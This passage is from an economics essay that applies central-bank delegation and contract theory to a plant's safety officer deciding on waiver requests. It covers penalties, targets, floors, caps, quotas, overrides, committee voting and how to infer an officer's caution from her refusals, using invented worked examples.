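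Management can get the same effect without finding stricter candidates. Schaling, Hoeberichts and Eijffinger (1998), in *Incentive schemes for central bankers under uncertainty*, explain that a penalty on the square of inflation is mathematically equivalent to appointing a conservative central banker. At the plant, a penalty of 0.3l² adds 0.6 to the weight every officer places on harm, so a pool with an average weight of 1 behaves like one with an average of 1.6.

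In *Inflation Targets and Contracts with Uncertain Central Banker Preferences*, Beetsma and Jensen (1998) find that the best linear charge beats the best target, and that a combination of the two does better still. The combination removes the average bias and all the variability that does not come from supply shocks. Their assumption about the hidden component matches the plant's when ω = 1, so the plant's equations can show how the combination works.

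Management sets a leniency target of +1, which is more lenient than the rule book, and a charge of 2. When leniency and output are both zero, each is 1 below its target, and granting a waiver brings both closer. The strict officer gives the leniency gap a weight of 1.5 and the output gap a weight of 0.5, while the lenient officer's weights are reversed. Each officer's temptation to grant a waiver therefore totals 2, which the charge cancels exactly.

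| Arrangement, at v = 0.25 | Loss if the average weight is 1 | Best average weight | Loss at that weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer alone | 2.50 | 2.5 | 1.89 |
| Target | 2.00 | 1.9 | 1.78 |
| Charge | 1.81 | 1.6 | 1.74 |
| Charge and target together | 1.75 | 1.5 | 1.70 |

For comparison, the loss is 2.00 if management decides for itself and 1.50 under full commitment. A charge also makes delegation worthwhile with a more varied pool. With a suitable charge and average weight, delegation is worthwhile until v reaches about 0.8, compared with 0.55 without a charge.

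No arrangement in the table reaches 1.50, because officers still respond differently to shocks. Beetsma and Jensen find that quadratic penalties only partly solve this problem, and that the excess variability may outweigh the whole advantage of delegating. In a plant with a shock variance of 16, the combined charge and target gives a loss of 5.30 even with the best average weight, compared with 5.00 when management decides for itself. Appointing an officer on these terms would be worthwhile only if v were below about 0.14.

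### Why the models disagree

Schaling and colleagues agree with Beetsma and Jensen that penalties work better than targets, and that combining a penalty with a conservative appointee works better than a penalty alone. But Schaling and colleagues reverse two of the earlier results, finding in their own model that the best penalty stays the same however uncertain the central banker's preferences are, and that the best target becomes stricter as this uncertainty grows.

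The difference comes from where the hidden component enters the banker's loss. Beetsma and Jensen, like Muscatelli, assume that the weights on inflation and output always add up to the same total, so a banker who minds inflation more minds output less. Schaling and colleagues let only the weight on inflation vary. Under their assumption, every officer at the plant would place a weight of 1 on output and would face a temptation of exactly T when nobody expects waivers. A charge of T would cancel it for all of them, so management would have no reason to charge more.

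Management has to change the target because average leniency now rises with uncertainty about the officer's weight on harm, as it did in the mixed pool of officers with weights of 1 and 3. If an officer's weight is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5 and there is no charge or target, the teams expect leniency of 1.14 instead of 1.00. Management must therefore set the target at −1.14 to bring the average back to zero.

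| What varies between officers, at v = 0.25 | Best charge | Best target |
|---|---|---|
| How they divide a fixed total weight between output and harm (Muscatelli; Beetsma and Jensen) | 1.11 | −1.00 |
| Only their weight on harm (Schaling and colleagues) | 1.00 | −1.14 |

Schaling and colleagues defend their assumption by citing several empirical studies that found higher inflation where inflation was more uncertain. This support is indirect because inflation can be uncertain for reasons unrelated to a central banker's preferences. In a 2003 comment on *Why Money Talks and Wealth Whispers*, which models the uncertainty in a similar way, Beetsma and Jensen objected that the approach has arbitrary effects on average policy, and that without these effects uncertainty about preferences is never desirable. In reply, Schaling and his co-authors corrected two propositions in the original paper but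 maintained that the uncertainty may be desirable if it steadies output enough.

The objection is strongest when there is no charge. Doubling both of an officer's weights then doesn't change what she does, so which weight a modeller holds fixed is largely a matter of convenience. Once she faces a charge, the size of her weights matters because it determines how much she cares about waivers compared with her pay. Management could ask former colleagues whether the officers most worried about accidents cared less than others about production, or just as much.

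The best charge for the plant depends little on which assumption fits the candidates. Using a charge of 1 where 1.11 would be best, or the reverse, adds less than 0.01 to the loss. Combining a charge with a target is less robust. If only the weight on harm varies, the combination gives a loss of 1.67, compared with 1.58 for a flat charge of 1. Managers who do not know which assumption fits their candidates have good reason to use the flat charge, which is also much easier to explain than a lenient target with a large charge.

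### Rare harms and imperfect measures

In the model, management charges the officer for leniency, but its aim is to prevent injuries. Charging her for accidents would address that directly, but serious accidents are too rare for this to work well. Suppose each waiver carries a one-in-10,000 chance of a serious accident. Management would have to charge her £1 million per accident for each waiver to cost her £100 on average. If the most she can lose is a £50,000 bonus, each waiver costs her only £5 on average.

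The accident record is also weak evidence about her. Over five years, an officer who grants 100 waivers a year has about a 95 per cent chance of no serious accident, and one who grants 50 has about a 98 per cent chance. Whether she paid a charge for accidents would therefore depend mostly on luck.

Waivers are common enough to count, but the count may be a poor measure of the danger. A flat charge is the same for postponing a spare pump's inspection as for postponing a relief valve's. Teams could also put several postponements into one request, or the officer could approve a delay informally. If only half of her leniency is logged, a charge of 1 has the effect of a charge of 0.5. The teams then expect leniency of 0.50, and with a known weight of 1 the loss rises from 1.50 to 1.63. Doubling the charge would correct this if the recorded share stayed at one half, but a higher charge gives her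 more reason to keep waivers off the log.

The penalty must also matter to the officer. Chortareas and Miller study a government that does not know how much its central banker cares about the incentive scheme compared with social welfare. The best penalty rate is inversely proportional to how much he cares about the scheme, so the government cannot set it without knowing this. If a banker who cares only about social welfare accepts a contract designed for a self-interested one, inflation is unexpectedly high and output rises above its natural rate. Such a banker may also have a reason to pose as self-interested at first. Marchetti (2008), in *Linear contracts, common agency and central bank preference uncertainty*, finds that inflation can also be unexpectedly low, with output below its natural rate.

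Suppose the teams at the plant believe that a charge of 1 will remove all average leniency. An officer indifferent to her bonus still grants an average leniency of 0.50. One who cares about her bonus twice as much as management assumed is stricter than the rule book by 0.50, and management's loss is 2.25, which is worse than if it had appointed nobody. The charge need not be money, since Muscatelli allows for damage to the banker's reputation instead, but management would find it even harder to judge how strong that penalty is.

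Chortareas and Miller observe that explicit contracts of this kind are rare in practice. One reason they give is that workable contracts are complicated to specify, and theorists usually prove that a best contract exists without describing how to operate it. They also mention the criticism that such incentives may be too weak to influence a central banker.

Even a well-designed charge works only if management can commit to collecting it. Enforcement is hardest when the officer has done nothing wrong. After a shock of −4, for example, she grants leniency of 2.00, exactly what management would want, and owes 2.00 for it. If she expects management to forgive the charge in bad months because that seems fair, the charge will no longer restrain her in those months, and the teams will plan on the extra waivers.

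Management could instead write exemptions into the contract beforehand. Persson and Tabellini (2024), in *Optimal Contracts and Inflation Targets Revisited*, recommend something similar for central banks that sometimes cannot cut interest rates further. Their simpler contract sets an inflation target only for periods when the bank can still cut rates, because at other times the credibility problem is that people expect too little inflation. By the same reasoning, the plant should exempt only conditions where expecting a waiver does not make the teams prepare less, such as a regional power failure that nobody could have planned for. A late delivery would not qualify, because the teams could have stocked spare parts. Persson and Tabellini consider accountability for results central to a successful monetary framework, and they regard how to change it in practice as a new and difficult challenge,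 at least as important as finding the best policy rule.

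## Limiting the officer's discretion

If management doesn't know how much the officer cares about a charge, it can restrict what she may decide without changing her pay. Economists call the range of decisions open to her the delegation set. She may make any decision in the set, and management only has to check that she hasn't gone outside it.

The figures below are arithmetic on invented values unless the text names a source for them.

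### A floor under an over-cautious officer

Bengt Holmström introduced this problem in 1977. Suppose the officer sets the activity level of a unit, such as how long it runs between inspections. Only she can observe the right level, θ, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0, the lowest level that could be right, and 1, the highest. Management's loss is the square of the gap between the level she chooses and θ. She is more cautious than management and always wants θ − b, so b measures her bias. The teams' expectations don't matter here, so there is no commitment problem, and management would like b to be zero.

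If she may choose any level, management loses b² every time, or 0.040 when b is 0.2. If management ignores her information and fixes the level at ½, its expected loss is 0.083. It can do better than either by setting a floor, f. She then chooses θ − b when that is above the floor, and f otherwise, which gives an expected loss of

f³/3 + b³/3 + b²(1 − f − b).

The derivative with respect to f is f² − b², so the best floor is f = b. When the officer chooses the floor, management can infer only that θ is between 0 and f + b. Its best guess is the midpoint, (f + b)/2, which equals the floor when f = b. At b = 0.2, this floor reduces the loss from 0.040 to 0.029.

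The more biased the officer is, the higher the floor should be, in line with the ally principle. Once b reaches ½, management does best to fix the level at ½. A ceiling wouldn't help, because she never wants to go above 1 − b.

If θ is 0, the unit should barely run, but the floor makes the officer run it at 0.2. Under squared loss, this error is no worse than running the unit 0.2 below the right level on an ordinary day. If running too hard could kill someone, management should set the floor lower or have none.

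### When the bias is unknown

If b is instead 0 or 0.4 with equal probability, the derivative becomes f² minus the average of b², so the best floor is the root mean square of the bias, √0.08, or about 0.28. This is higher than the average bias of 0.2 because large biases do disproportionate damage. The floor makes some of an unbiased officer's decisions worse, but management accepts this to restrain a biased one. Keeping the floor at 0.2 would add less than 0.002 to the loss.

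If the officer might be reckless and want θ + 0.2, a floor at 0.2 does nothing, because she never wants to go below it. Management needs a ceiling at 0.8 instead. *Optimal Delegation under Unknown Bias* (Tanner, 2018) solves this version, in which the agent always wants to go too high.

| Officer's bias | Best limit | Loss without it | Loss with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too cautious by 0.2 | Floor at 0.20 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
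| Too cautious by 0 or 0.4 | Floor at 0.28 | 0.080 | 0.044 |
| Too cautious or too reckless by 0.2 | Floor at 0.20, ceiling at 0.80 | 0.040 | 0.029 |

In the bottom row, management doesn't know whether the officer leans towards caution or recklessness, but it loses no more than if it knew. A cautious officer never wants to go above 0.8 and a reckless one never wants to go below 0.2, so the lower limit restrains only the cautious officer and the upper limit only the reckless one. Management is hurt more here by not knowing how far she leans than by not knowing which way.

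Management might try to discover her bias by letting her choose between rule books before she learns θ. Tanner mentions that regulators gave the regional Bell telephone companies such a choice, between price caps and earnings-sharing plans. But a more cautious officer prefers a lower floor, while management wants to give her a higher one. Tanner proves that if the rule books contain only unbroken ranges, management does at least as well by giving every officer the same range.

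Rule books with gaps can sometimes separate the officers. Suppose management's loss is the distance from θ, and b is 0.1 or 0.4 with equal probability. The best single floor is 0.25. Adapting one of Tanner's examples, management could offer one rule book that permits levels from 0.25 to 0.4 and from 0.6 to 0.9, and another that permits levels from 0.26 to 0.6. The milder officer chooses the rule book with the gap because she often wants levels above 0.6. The more cautious officer never wants levels that high, so she accepts a slightly higher floor to keep the levels between 0.4 and 0.6. Management gains a little from her higher floor. The gap doesn't change management's average loss, because it moves the milder officer's choices further from θ in some cases and closer in others, and these effects balance.

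Squared losses give larger misses more weight. Tanner finds that if the loss grows with the square of the miss, or more steeply, a menu never beats a single range, whatever the number of possible biases and their probabilities. The floor of 0.28 is therefore the best possible arrangement for those two officers, as long as management makes no payments. The proof assumes that θ is uniform and unrelated to the bias.

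### When uncertainty justifies more discretion

In these examples, management knows that if a limit stops the officer from choosing her favourite level, she will choose the nearest level she is allowed. With two or more decisions, her response may be much harder to predict. If management limits how much ventilation she can order, she may compensate with extra inspections, or give up on ventilation and evacuate the area.

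Alonso and colleagues study a principal who knows what the agent would do if unrestricted, but not how she ranks the alternatives, and who judges each set of permitted decisions by the worst she might do with it. In one example, the decision has two dimensions, the agent wants to match the state exactly, and the principal wants a response only λ times as large. This might describe an over-cautious officer who sets two precautions, if management wants each at 60 per cent of the level she would choose (λ = 0.6). If the state is equally likely to be anywhere in a disc of radius 1 and management knows her preferences, it should confine her choices to a disc of radius λ/(2 − λ), or about 0.43. If it doesn't know how she ranks the alternatives, it should not restrict her at all.

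Management should sometimes give the officer less discretion when it is uncertain about her preferences. If it wants only 40 per cent of her precautions, it should allow her a disc of radius 0.25 when it knows her preferences and no choice when it does not know them. The switch comes at λ = ½. A partial restriction is unattractive because she could respond to it in many ways.

In another example from Alonso and colleagues, the two parties disagree on some decisions and agree on others. If the officer cannot have her way on the contested decisions, she may distort the uncontested ones. Full discretion is best when there are enough uncontested decisions. With squared losses, their condition requires more than twelve uncontested decisions for each contested one, although full discretion might also be best with fewer. A plant that agrees with its officer about nearly everything might reasonably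 give her full discretion.

This reason for extra discretion does not apply when the officer makes only one decision along a single scale. Alonso and colleagues find that the best set is then an unbroken range, the same one as in Holmström's analysis. So this argument gives management no reason to lower the floor in the earlier example.

### When management does not know how often danger arises

The floor calculation also assumed that every θ was equally likely. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers a principal who doesn't know the probabilities and wants to minimize her largest loss in any state. If she must announce one fixed set, she should give the agent full discretion when the bias is at most ½ and none when it is larger. If a fixed set lets the decision vary with the state, the agent will miss her preferred decision by at least the full bias in some state.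 With an officer whose bias is 0.2, a floor at 0.2 therefore improves the average but not the worst case.

The principal can do better by choosing the delegation set at random. The best rule always offers one default action, always leaves a gap next to it, and sometimes offers a range of actions beyond the gap. For an over-cautious officer with a bias of ½, the default would be an activity level of about 0.59. She could never choose a level between 0.41 and 0.59, but a lottery would sometimes allow her to go lower. The gap stops her from trimming activity slightly, so she departs from the default only when she has a strong reason. The largest expected loss falls from 0.25 to about 0.17.

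He and colleagues show that the same rule is still best if the principal knows only an upper limit on the bias. Management would then design the rule for the most cautious officer it might have. But a safety department would struggle to defend a lottery over whether its officer could slow down a dangerous unit. The benefit is also small when the bias is modest. At b = 0.2, the rule reduces the largest loss by less than 2 per cent, so management would lose almost nothing by dropping the lottery.

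### One limit over many decisions

When an officer decides many cases, each decision reveals less about her preferences, but management can set limits on all the decisions together. *Aligned Delegation* (Frankel, 2011) applies a worst-case rule to such limits. Under the limits that are best by this rule, every type of agent behaves as if she shared the principal's preferences.

Suppose the officer sets the activity levels of several units at once and must make them average ½. If she wants each level to be b lower than management does, lowering one forces her to raise another, so her bias cannot affect her choices. She sets each unit at its own θ plus whatever common amount brings the average to ½, as an officer with no bias would. Frankel calls this a budget and compares it to a school letting a teacher give any grades as long as the class average is 3.0.

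The average of the true θs will rarely be exactly ½, so the budget introduces its own error. If the units' θs are independent, management's expected loss per unit is 1/(12N), where N is the number of units. If each pair has a correlation of ½, the loss shrinks much more slowly as N grows.

| Number of units | Loss per unit, independent | Loss per unit, correlation ½ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
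| 3 | 0.028 | 0.056 |
| 10 | 0.008 | 0.046 |
| 100 | 0.001 | 0.042 |

With three or more independent units, the budget does better than the floor for a known bias of 0.2, and it doesn't require management to know the bias. If the correlation between units is ½, the budget does worse than that floor however many units there are.

Frankel recommends other rules when management knows less. If it knows only that the officer agrees that better cases deserve better treatment, it can fix in advance what each rank receives and ask her to rank the cases. At the plant, she might rank a month's waiver requests by risk, and the safest 80 per cent would go ahead. If she has to decide each case before seeing the next, she can choose from a fixed list of decisions, using each one once. Frankel proves that such a quota gives management the best worst-case outcome when both parties have quadratic losses.

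In theory, limits of this kind can even remove the effect of an unknown caution weight if management fixes both the average and the spread of the officer's decisions, as Frankel suggests for biases that make an agent too moderate or too extreme. Suppose that leniency must average zero over a long period, with a variance of 1. The officer can then choose only which months receive the waivers, and anyone who minds lost output at all will favour the months with the worst shocks. Over enough months, her rule approaches l = −ε/2 whatever her weight, and management's loss approaches 1.50, the level under full commitment. To set this limit, management must know the variance of the shocks. The period must also be long, because towards the end the teams can work out how much leniency remains and plan on it. In the earlier two-month example, averaging made matters worse.

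### When a quota on refusals is dangerous

A quota on refusals is a better way to control an officer who might be too cautious when she receives many requests than when she receives few. Suppose one waiver request in five is dangerous and the officer can always tell which, so management lets her refuse at most a fifth of the requests. If she receives 1,000 independent requests, she will on average have to approve about 5 dangerous ones, or 2.5 per cent of the dangerous requests. If she receives only 10, more than two will be dangerous about 32 per cent of the time, and she will on average have to approve about 24 per cent of the dangerous requests.

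A quota on refusals fails worst when many requests are dangerous in the same year, and a large number of requests doesn't protect against this if the dangers share a cause. If a faulty batch of seals makes 500 of the 1,000 requests dangerous, an officer who can refuse only 200 must approve at least 300 of the dangerous ones.

Management could exempt emergencies from a quota, but a very cautious officer would then call many more cases emergencies. Management could ask an outside engineer to confirm each one, but this would cause delays and make the result depend on the engineer's own caution. A quota is safer for many small decisions with limited consequences, such as the order in which to replace worn gaskets, than for permission to run a reactor with a failed alarm.

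The officer must also agree with management about which cases are more dangerous. An officer who cares mainly about burns may rank a toxic leak too low, and a quota will not correct that. Alonso and colleagues find that a single linear quota is not optimal when the principal is very unsure how the agent trades one dimension of a decision against another. Frankel's budget avoids this problem because every type of officer he considers in that setting would divide a given total the same way.

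### Limits and the evidence people provide

Often the officer doesn't know the facts until the teams show her. A team that wants to run a pump for longer might submit vibration readings, and the officer decides how much testing to demand for each extra month. *Delegated Costly Screening* (Malladi, 2021) models this arrangement. A policymaker restricts the awards that a screener may give, and the screener then offers applicants larger awards for more burdensome evidence. The policymaker and the screener both dislike wrong awards and burdening applicants, but they weigh these concerns differently.

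If the officer worries more about errors than management does, a floor on extensions solves the problem completely. Left to herself, such an officer would give a team with little evidence almost no extension and demand a great deal of testing for a long one. Management therefore requires her to give every team at least the shortest extension that management would have given. Malladi proves that she can then do no better than to choose the terms management would have chosen. Management needs to know only that she worries more about errors than it does, not how much more.

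The floor has no effect on a screener who worries more about the applicants' burden, because she already gives generous awards for little evidence. There may be no restriction on her that improves on full discretion, and any that does has gaps and depends on her exact preferences. A restriction that helps with one such screener will do worse than full discretion with some other screener who leans the same way. Malladi suggests that US drug regulators may worry chiefly about approving the wrong products, while aviation regulators may be reluctant to impose a costly process on Boeing. If so, the floor would restrain only the drug regulators.

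In practice, this means pressing the screener to worry more about errors and then setting the floor. This supports choosing a cautious officer and limiting her strictness, since unknown caution is easier to restrain than unknown laxity. In the main model, both parties judge the outcome by the worst type of applicant. Malladi gets the same result for average losses if the loss from an error grows faster than the error itself and the loss from the applicants' burden grows in proportion to the burden.

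Limits can also affect how much the officer investigates for herself. Ball and Gao find in *Benefiting from bias* that the best set of permitted decisions for encouraging a biased agent to gather information has a cap and excludes decisions at or near the one she would favour before investigating. An officer who usually settles for a 10 per cent cut in activity would have to choose between a smaller and a larger cut, which gives her a reason to find out which is right. The disadvantage is that she could not choose a 10 per cent cut even though it will sometimes be the best decision for everyone.

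### A cap on waivers

The commitment problem means management has to restrain leniency as well as excessive caution. Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe (2005) studied a decision-maker who shares the principal's goals but is tempted to depart from them over time. According to Frankel's summary, they found conditions under which the best rule in each period lets the decision-maker choose anything below a cutoff.

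Suppose shocks at the plant are spread evenly between −3.46 and 3.46, which gives the usual variance of 4. The officer shares management's weight, and management caps leniency at 1. She reaches the cap in about two months in five, average leniency falls from 1.00 to 0.41, and the expected loss falls from 2.00 to 1.78. The officer with the best known weight gives a slightly lower loss of 1.73.

The cap is more valuable if management doesn't know the officer's weight. Suppose she comes from a pool that agrees with management on average, with a hidden component of +½ or −½. The cap lowers the loss from 2.50 to 1.79. A charge for each waiver does about as well, lowering it to 1.81, but the cap works even if she is indifferent to money. Most of the damage came from lenient officers in bad months, and the cap prevents it.

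A cap also prevents a full response to the worst shocks. If the officer shares management's weight and shocks are ±1 in seven months out of eight and ±5 in the eighth, the variance is still 4, but the best cap lowers the loss only to 1.89. Management would like to limit leniency in ordinary months and relax the limit in extraordinary ones.

### An override for extreme cases

In 1992, Susanne Lohmann proposed an arrangement for central banks in which a policymaker appoints a conservative central banker but can still override her by accepting a penalty. The central banker follows her own judgement when shocks are small. When a shock is large enough to make an override worthwhile, she gives way just enough to avoid one. The policymaker therefore influences her decisions without having to override her.

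Suppose the plant's officer has a weight of 3 and management can override her at a cost of 0.36. After the teams have planned, management's gain from an override is the square of the gap between her leniency and the leniency it would choose, so she avoids an override by staying within 0.6 of its choice. After a shock of −1, she grants 0.60 and management would prefer 1.20, which is just within that limit. After a shock of −5, she would like to grant 1.60 and management would prefer 3.20, so she grants 2.60, the least that avoids an override. When a shock is more severe than −1, she offsets half of any further increase in its size, just as management would.

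| Cost of overriding an officer with a weight of 3 | Management's expected loss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 |
| 0.10 | 1.70 |
| 0.36 | 1.69 |
| 1.00 | 1.75 |
| Too high ever to use | 1.81 |

The best level of difficulty for an override is somewhere between the extremes, but the loss changes little across a wide range, so management needn't measure the difficulty exactly. Requiring a public explanation or a board vote might be enough to discourage casual overrides.

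### The override when her weight is unknown

Management can use the override without knowing the officer's weight. It compares her decision with the one it would make, and the cost of overriding limits how far apart the two can be. Suppose the hidden component is again +½ or −½ in a pool with an average weight of 3. An override that costs 0.36 reduces the loss from 1.90 to 1.70, which is only about 0.01 more than if management knew her weight.

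The uncertainty still has some effect. In an ordinary bad month, the threat of an override makes a very strict officer more lenient but does not affect a milder one, so average leniency rises from 0.39 to 0.49. Nolan and Schaling, in *Monetary Policy Uncertainty and Central Bank Accountability*, find a similar tendency in a simple model of central banking, where more uncertainty about the bank's preferences leads to worse inflation.

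The more serious difficulty is that management must be able to see the shock. Suppose it sees only how much leniency the officer grants, and she does not try to hide anything. Without an override, a strict officer from this pool would grant about 0.8 after a shock of −5, and a milder one about 0.9 after a shock of −1. If management knew her weight, it could tell an extraordinary month from an ordinary one by her decision. Because it does not, it might override a reasonable decision or leave a serious mistake alone. An override is therefore most useful when somebody else can recognise the emergency, such as a regional power failure, and offers little protection when the officer is the only person able to judge the problem, such as a corroded valve.

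The override also needs to stay equally hard for management to use each time. If it gets easier with each use, the teams will expect more leniency and the officer will give way sooner. Production managers may also describe ordinary months as emergencies, just as an over-cautious officer could if a quota had an exemption for emergencies.

### Committees and their voting rules

Averaging the views of several board members helps when management sets a floor, as it did when the caution weight was unknown. Suppose each potential member is too cautious by 0 or 0.4 with equal probability. With a single officer, the best floor is 0.28 and the loss is 0.044. If four independent members average their preferred activity levels, the best floor falls to about 0.22 and the loss to 0.033. Averaging therefore removes nearly three-quarters of the loss caused by not knowing the officer's bias.

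Majority voting gives no such benefit here. With three members, or any other odd number, the middle one decides, and she is as likely to have a bias of 0.4 as a single officer is. Voting helps when most people's views lie near the middle, as in the model by Hefeker and Zimmer described earlier. Even then, a committee that votes needs about 57 per cent more members to be as predictable as one that averages its members' views, and this figure is only a rough guide for very small committees.

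Real committees often mix procedures. Hefeker and Zimmer consider a committee with a chair who has special influence, internal members who agree on a common view, and external members who vote. To make decisions as predictable as possible, the organisation should give more influence to the people whose preferences it knows better, but not all of it to any one of them. If the other members average their views, the chair's best share of the influence is the variance of their average divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the chair's own target. A chair who is as unpredictable as each of four other members should have a fifth of the influence, the same as everyone else. If her variance is a quarter of each other member's, she should have half.

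This analysis assumes that members state their views honestly, and Hefeker and Zimmer exclude strategic voting. Averaging gives members a reason to exaggerate. If three members of a committee of four propose θ, a cautious fourth member who wants the result to be θ − 0.4 can get it by proposing θ − 1.6. She can't do this under a majority vote, because making her proposal more extreme doesn't move the middle one. A committee that averages could limit the range of proposals, or give each member's records to someone outside the committee who can check them for exaggeration. Otherwise, an organisation that expects its members to exaggerate may do better with a vote, even though the result depends more on who is in the middle.

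## Estimating the officer's caution from words and decisions

Management can also try to learn how much weight the officer gives to safety, since uncertainty about this adds to management's expected loss. What candidates say provides some evidence before the appointment, and the officer's decisions provide more afterwards. The figures for the plant and its candidates are again invented.

### What candidates can show

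If management appointed whoever claimed to be most cautious, every candidate who wanted the post would make the claim, because making it has no downside. Management would learn nothing from it. In *Reputational Constraints on Monetary Policy* (1986), Rogoff expects the public to ignore a government's pronouncements for much the same reason, unless concrete measures back them.

A costly action can separate cautious candidates from ordinary ones only if it costs the cautious less and the value of the post lies between the two costs. Suppose the post is worth £40,000 more to any candidate than her next-best job. Management cannot use a safety diploma that costs everyone the same to tell the two kinds of candidate apart, because both would buy it at £10,000 to get the post and neither would at £50,000.

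Suppose a candidate would have lost a £60,000 bonus by refusing a risky request in her last job. A cautious candidate values avoiding the harm at £30,000 and an ordinary one at £5,000, so refusing has a net cost of £30,000 for the cautious candidate and £55,000 for the ordinary one. If the new post is worth £40,000 to either of them, only the cautious candidate would refuse in order to win it. The same is true for any bonus between £45,000 and £70,000.

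Decisions that a candidate made before she thought of applying can separate the two kinds of candidate with a smaller bonus at stake. She had no job to gain by refusing, so she would have given up even £20,000 only if the harm mattered more to her than the money. But if plants start to hire on such records, ambitious people will refuse requests to help them get the next job, and giving up a bonus that small will no longer separate the two kinds.

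| Part of the record | Does it cost a cautious candidate less? |
|---|---|
| Certificates, courses and statements at interview | Hardly, if at all |
| Few serious accidents | No, since this depends mostly on luck and on the site |
| Refusals that her employer's rules required | No, because either kind would have refused |
| Refusals that cost her a bonus or promotion | Yes, if someone can confirm the cost and the request was a close call |
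| Resignation over a safety dispute | Yes, if she gave up a good job, but not if she was about to lose it |
| Years in a poorly paid inspectorate | Yes, if she turned down better-paid production work |

The terms of the post can also discourage less cautious candidates from applying. Suppose the officer will receive 200 requests a year and pay £500 for each waiver she grants. A candidate who expects to grant 80 would pay £40,000, and one who expects to grant 120 would pay £60,000. If the post is worth £50,000 to each of them before the charge, only the first will apply. The second could pay less by refusing more requests than she thinks right, but she would lose output, which matters more to her than to the first candidate.

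Some evidence is hard to fake because the candidate has no control over it, such as the inflation he or she has lived through. Malmendier, Nagel and Yan (2016), in *The Making of Hawks and Doves*, studied votes from March 1951 to January 2014 on the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates. Hawks give priority to fighting inflation, and doves to growth and jobs. The economists estimated each member's inflation forecast from the inflation of his or her lifetime, and found that these estimates helped to predict the votes. In another version of the paper, Malmendier and colleagues found that the estimates also helped to predict the tone of members' speeches and the differences between their published inflation projections.

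In *Perceived FOMC*, Bordo and Istrefi (2023) found that members were more likely to be hawks if they had graduated from a university linked to the Chicago school of economics. Doves were likely to have studied at universities with strong Keynesian beliefs and to have been born when unemployment was high.

For a safety officer, the nearest equivalent to inflation experience might be an accident she lived through or the industry that trained her. Management would learn more from this about people with her background than about the weight she herself puts on safety. Her history might also have shaped her expectations rather than her caution. In the study of inflation experience, members' histories affect how much inflation they expect, so a hawk may foresee more inflation than a dove who dislikes it just as much. Similarly, an officer who has seen an explosion may think explosions more likely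 without minding them more, and a few years of reassuring data could change her mind.

### Learning from a record of refusals

Suppose a cautious officer refuses 60 per cent of waiver requests and an ordinary one refuses 40 per cent. Management thinks its new officer is equally likely to be either. Each refusal multiplies the odds that she is cautious by 60/40, or 1.5, and each approval divides them by 1.5. If she refuses seven of her first ten requests, the odds that she is cautious are 1.5⁴, or about 5 to 1, a probability of about 84 per cent.

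To be 95 per cent sure that an officer is cautious, management needs odds of 19 to 1. This requires her refusals to outnumber her approvals by about 7.3, which means eight in practice because the difference must be a whole number. A cautious officer's refusals outnumber her approvals by 0.2 per decision on average, so she takes an average of 40 decisions to reach a difference of eight. About one ordinary officer in 26 would also reach it at some point by chance.

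Management would have its answer in about four months at a plant with ten requests a month, but would need more than three years at a plant with one. Halving the difference in refusal rates between the two kinds of officer quadruples the number of decisions needed, so management would need about 147 if the rates were 55 and 45 per cent.

Management's starting belief matters too. If one candidate in five is cautious, seven refusals in ten decisions raise the probability that the officer is cautious to just 56 per cent, and reaching 95 per cent takes about 53 decisions.

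### What else a refusal can mean

The calculation treats all requests as alike. Suppose that a quarter of them are plainly dangerous and that any officer would refuse those. An ordinary officer also refuses a fifth of the rest, so she refuses 40 per cent in total. In a year when half the requests are dangerous, the same officer refuses 60 per cent. Management would then become steadily more certain, wrongly, that she is cautious.

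If management cannot tell whether the year was normal or bad, and thinks both equally likely, a refusal rate of 60 per cent leaves it at even odds on whether the officer is cautious or ordinary, however many decisions it counts. It needs somebody else to grade the requests. Management can then leave out the plainly dangerous ones, which both kinds of officer would refuse. Among the rest, a cautious officer refuses about 47 per cent and an ordinary one 20 per cent. This way, in a normal year, management would need about 22 requests instead of 36 to be 95 per cent sure which kind of officer it has.

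Requests may also be related. Ten refusals to postpone work on the same worn pump are closer to one decision than to ten.

Private information is harder to allow for. The officer may have heard a bearing grinding, while management sees only a form. *What Kind of Transparency?* describes a similar problem in monetary policy. When a central bank eases, the public cannot tell whether it is responding to a shock or has changed its objectives, and only a change in objectives should alter what the public expects of it later.

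Rogoff reviews Matthew Canzoneri's proposal for how the public could restrain a central bank without solving this problem. The bank acts on its own forecast of the demand for money, which nobody else can check. The public expects no inflation until actual inflation crosses a threshold, and then expects high inflation for one period. If the threshold is set correctly, the bank aims for zero inflation. But the public sometimes punishes the bank for an honest forecasting error, and the public learns nothing about the bank's preferences because it knew them from the start. Rogoff asks how millions of people would settle on this arrangement. At the plant, management could write the threshold down, although the officer would sometimes be held responsible for bad luck.

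Doubt about the effects of a waiver, or Brainard caution, can look exactly like a larger caution weight. Suppose each unit of leniency adds 1 to output on average, with a variance of s². For given plans, the officer chooses

l = (lᵉ + T − ε)/(1 + s² + w).

Her decision on a waiver depends only on the sum of s² and w. An officer with a weight of 1 and an s² of 0.9 grants the same waivers as one with a weight of 1.9 who is sure of the waivers' effect, so the plant cannot tell them apart from any log of waivers. It might be able to from their decisions about ventilation, because there doubt and a larger weight have opposite effects. Measuring what each waiver achieves could also help. The officer's doubt should shrink as results come in, and if doubt was the reason for her refusals, she will become more lenient.

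### An officer who knows that people are watching

The officer may also refuse requests in order to influence what people think of her. If the teams expect fewer waivers after seeing her refuse, refusing now makes her job easier later, however much weight she gives to safety.

Backus and Driffill (1984), in *Inflation and Reputation*, modelled a government's credibility in this way, using a theory of reputation developed by David Kreps and Robert Wilson. Rogoff describes a related version from Barro's *Reputation and monetary policy*. The policymaker is one of two types, and the public doesn't know which. One type cannot break a promise of zero inflation, while the other can break it without penalty. If the term is long enough, neither type inflates at first, because the uncommitted type gains by posing as committed. Later the uncommitted type inflates with some probability, and in the last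 period it inflates for certain.

A two-month version of the plant example, without shocks, shows why an ordinary officer benefits from imitating a committed one. Suppose the officer is equally likely to be committed to granting no waivers or to be an ordinary officer with a weight of 1. If the ordinary officer grants none in the first month, the teams learn nothing about which type she is. They expect leniency of only 0.33 in the second month, when she grants 0.67. By waiting, she gives up a gain of 0.25 in the first month but reduces her loss in the second from 1.00 to 0.44. She would still wait if the teams thought there was only a 16 per cent chance that she was committed.

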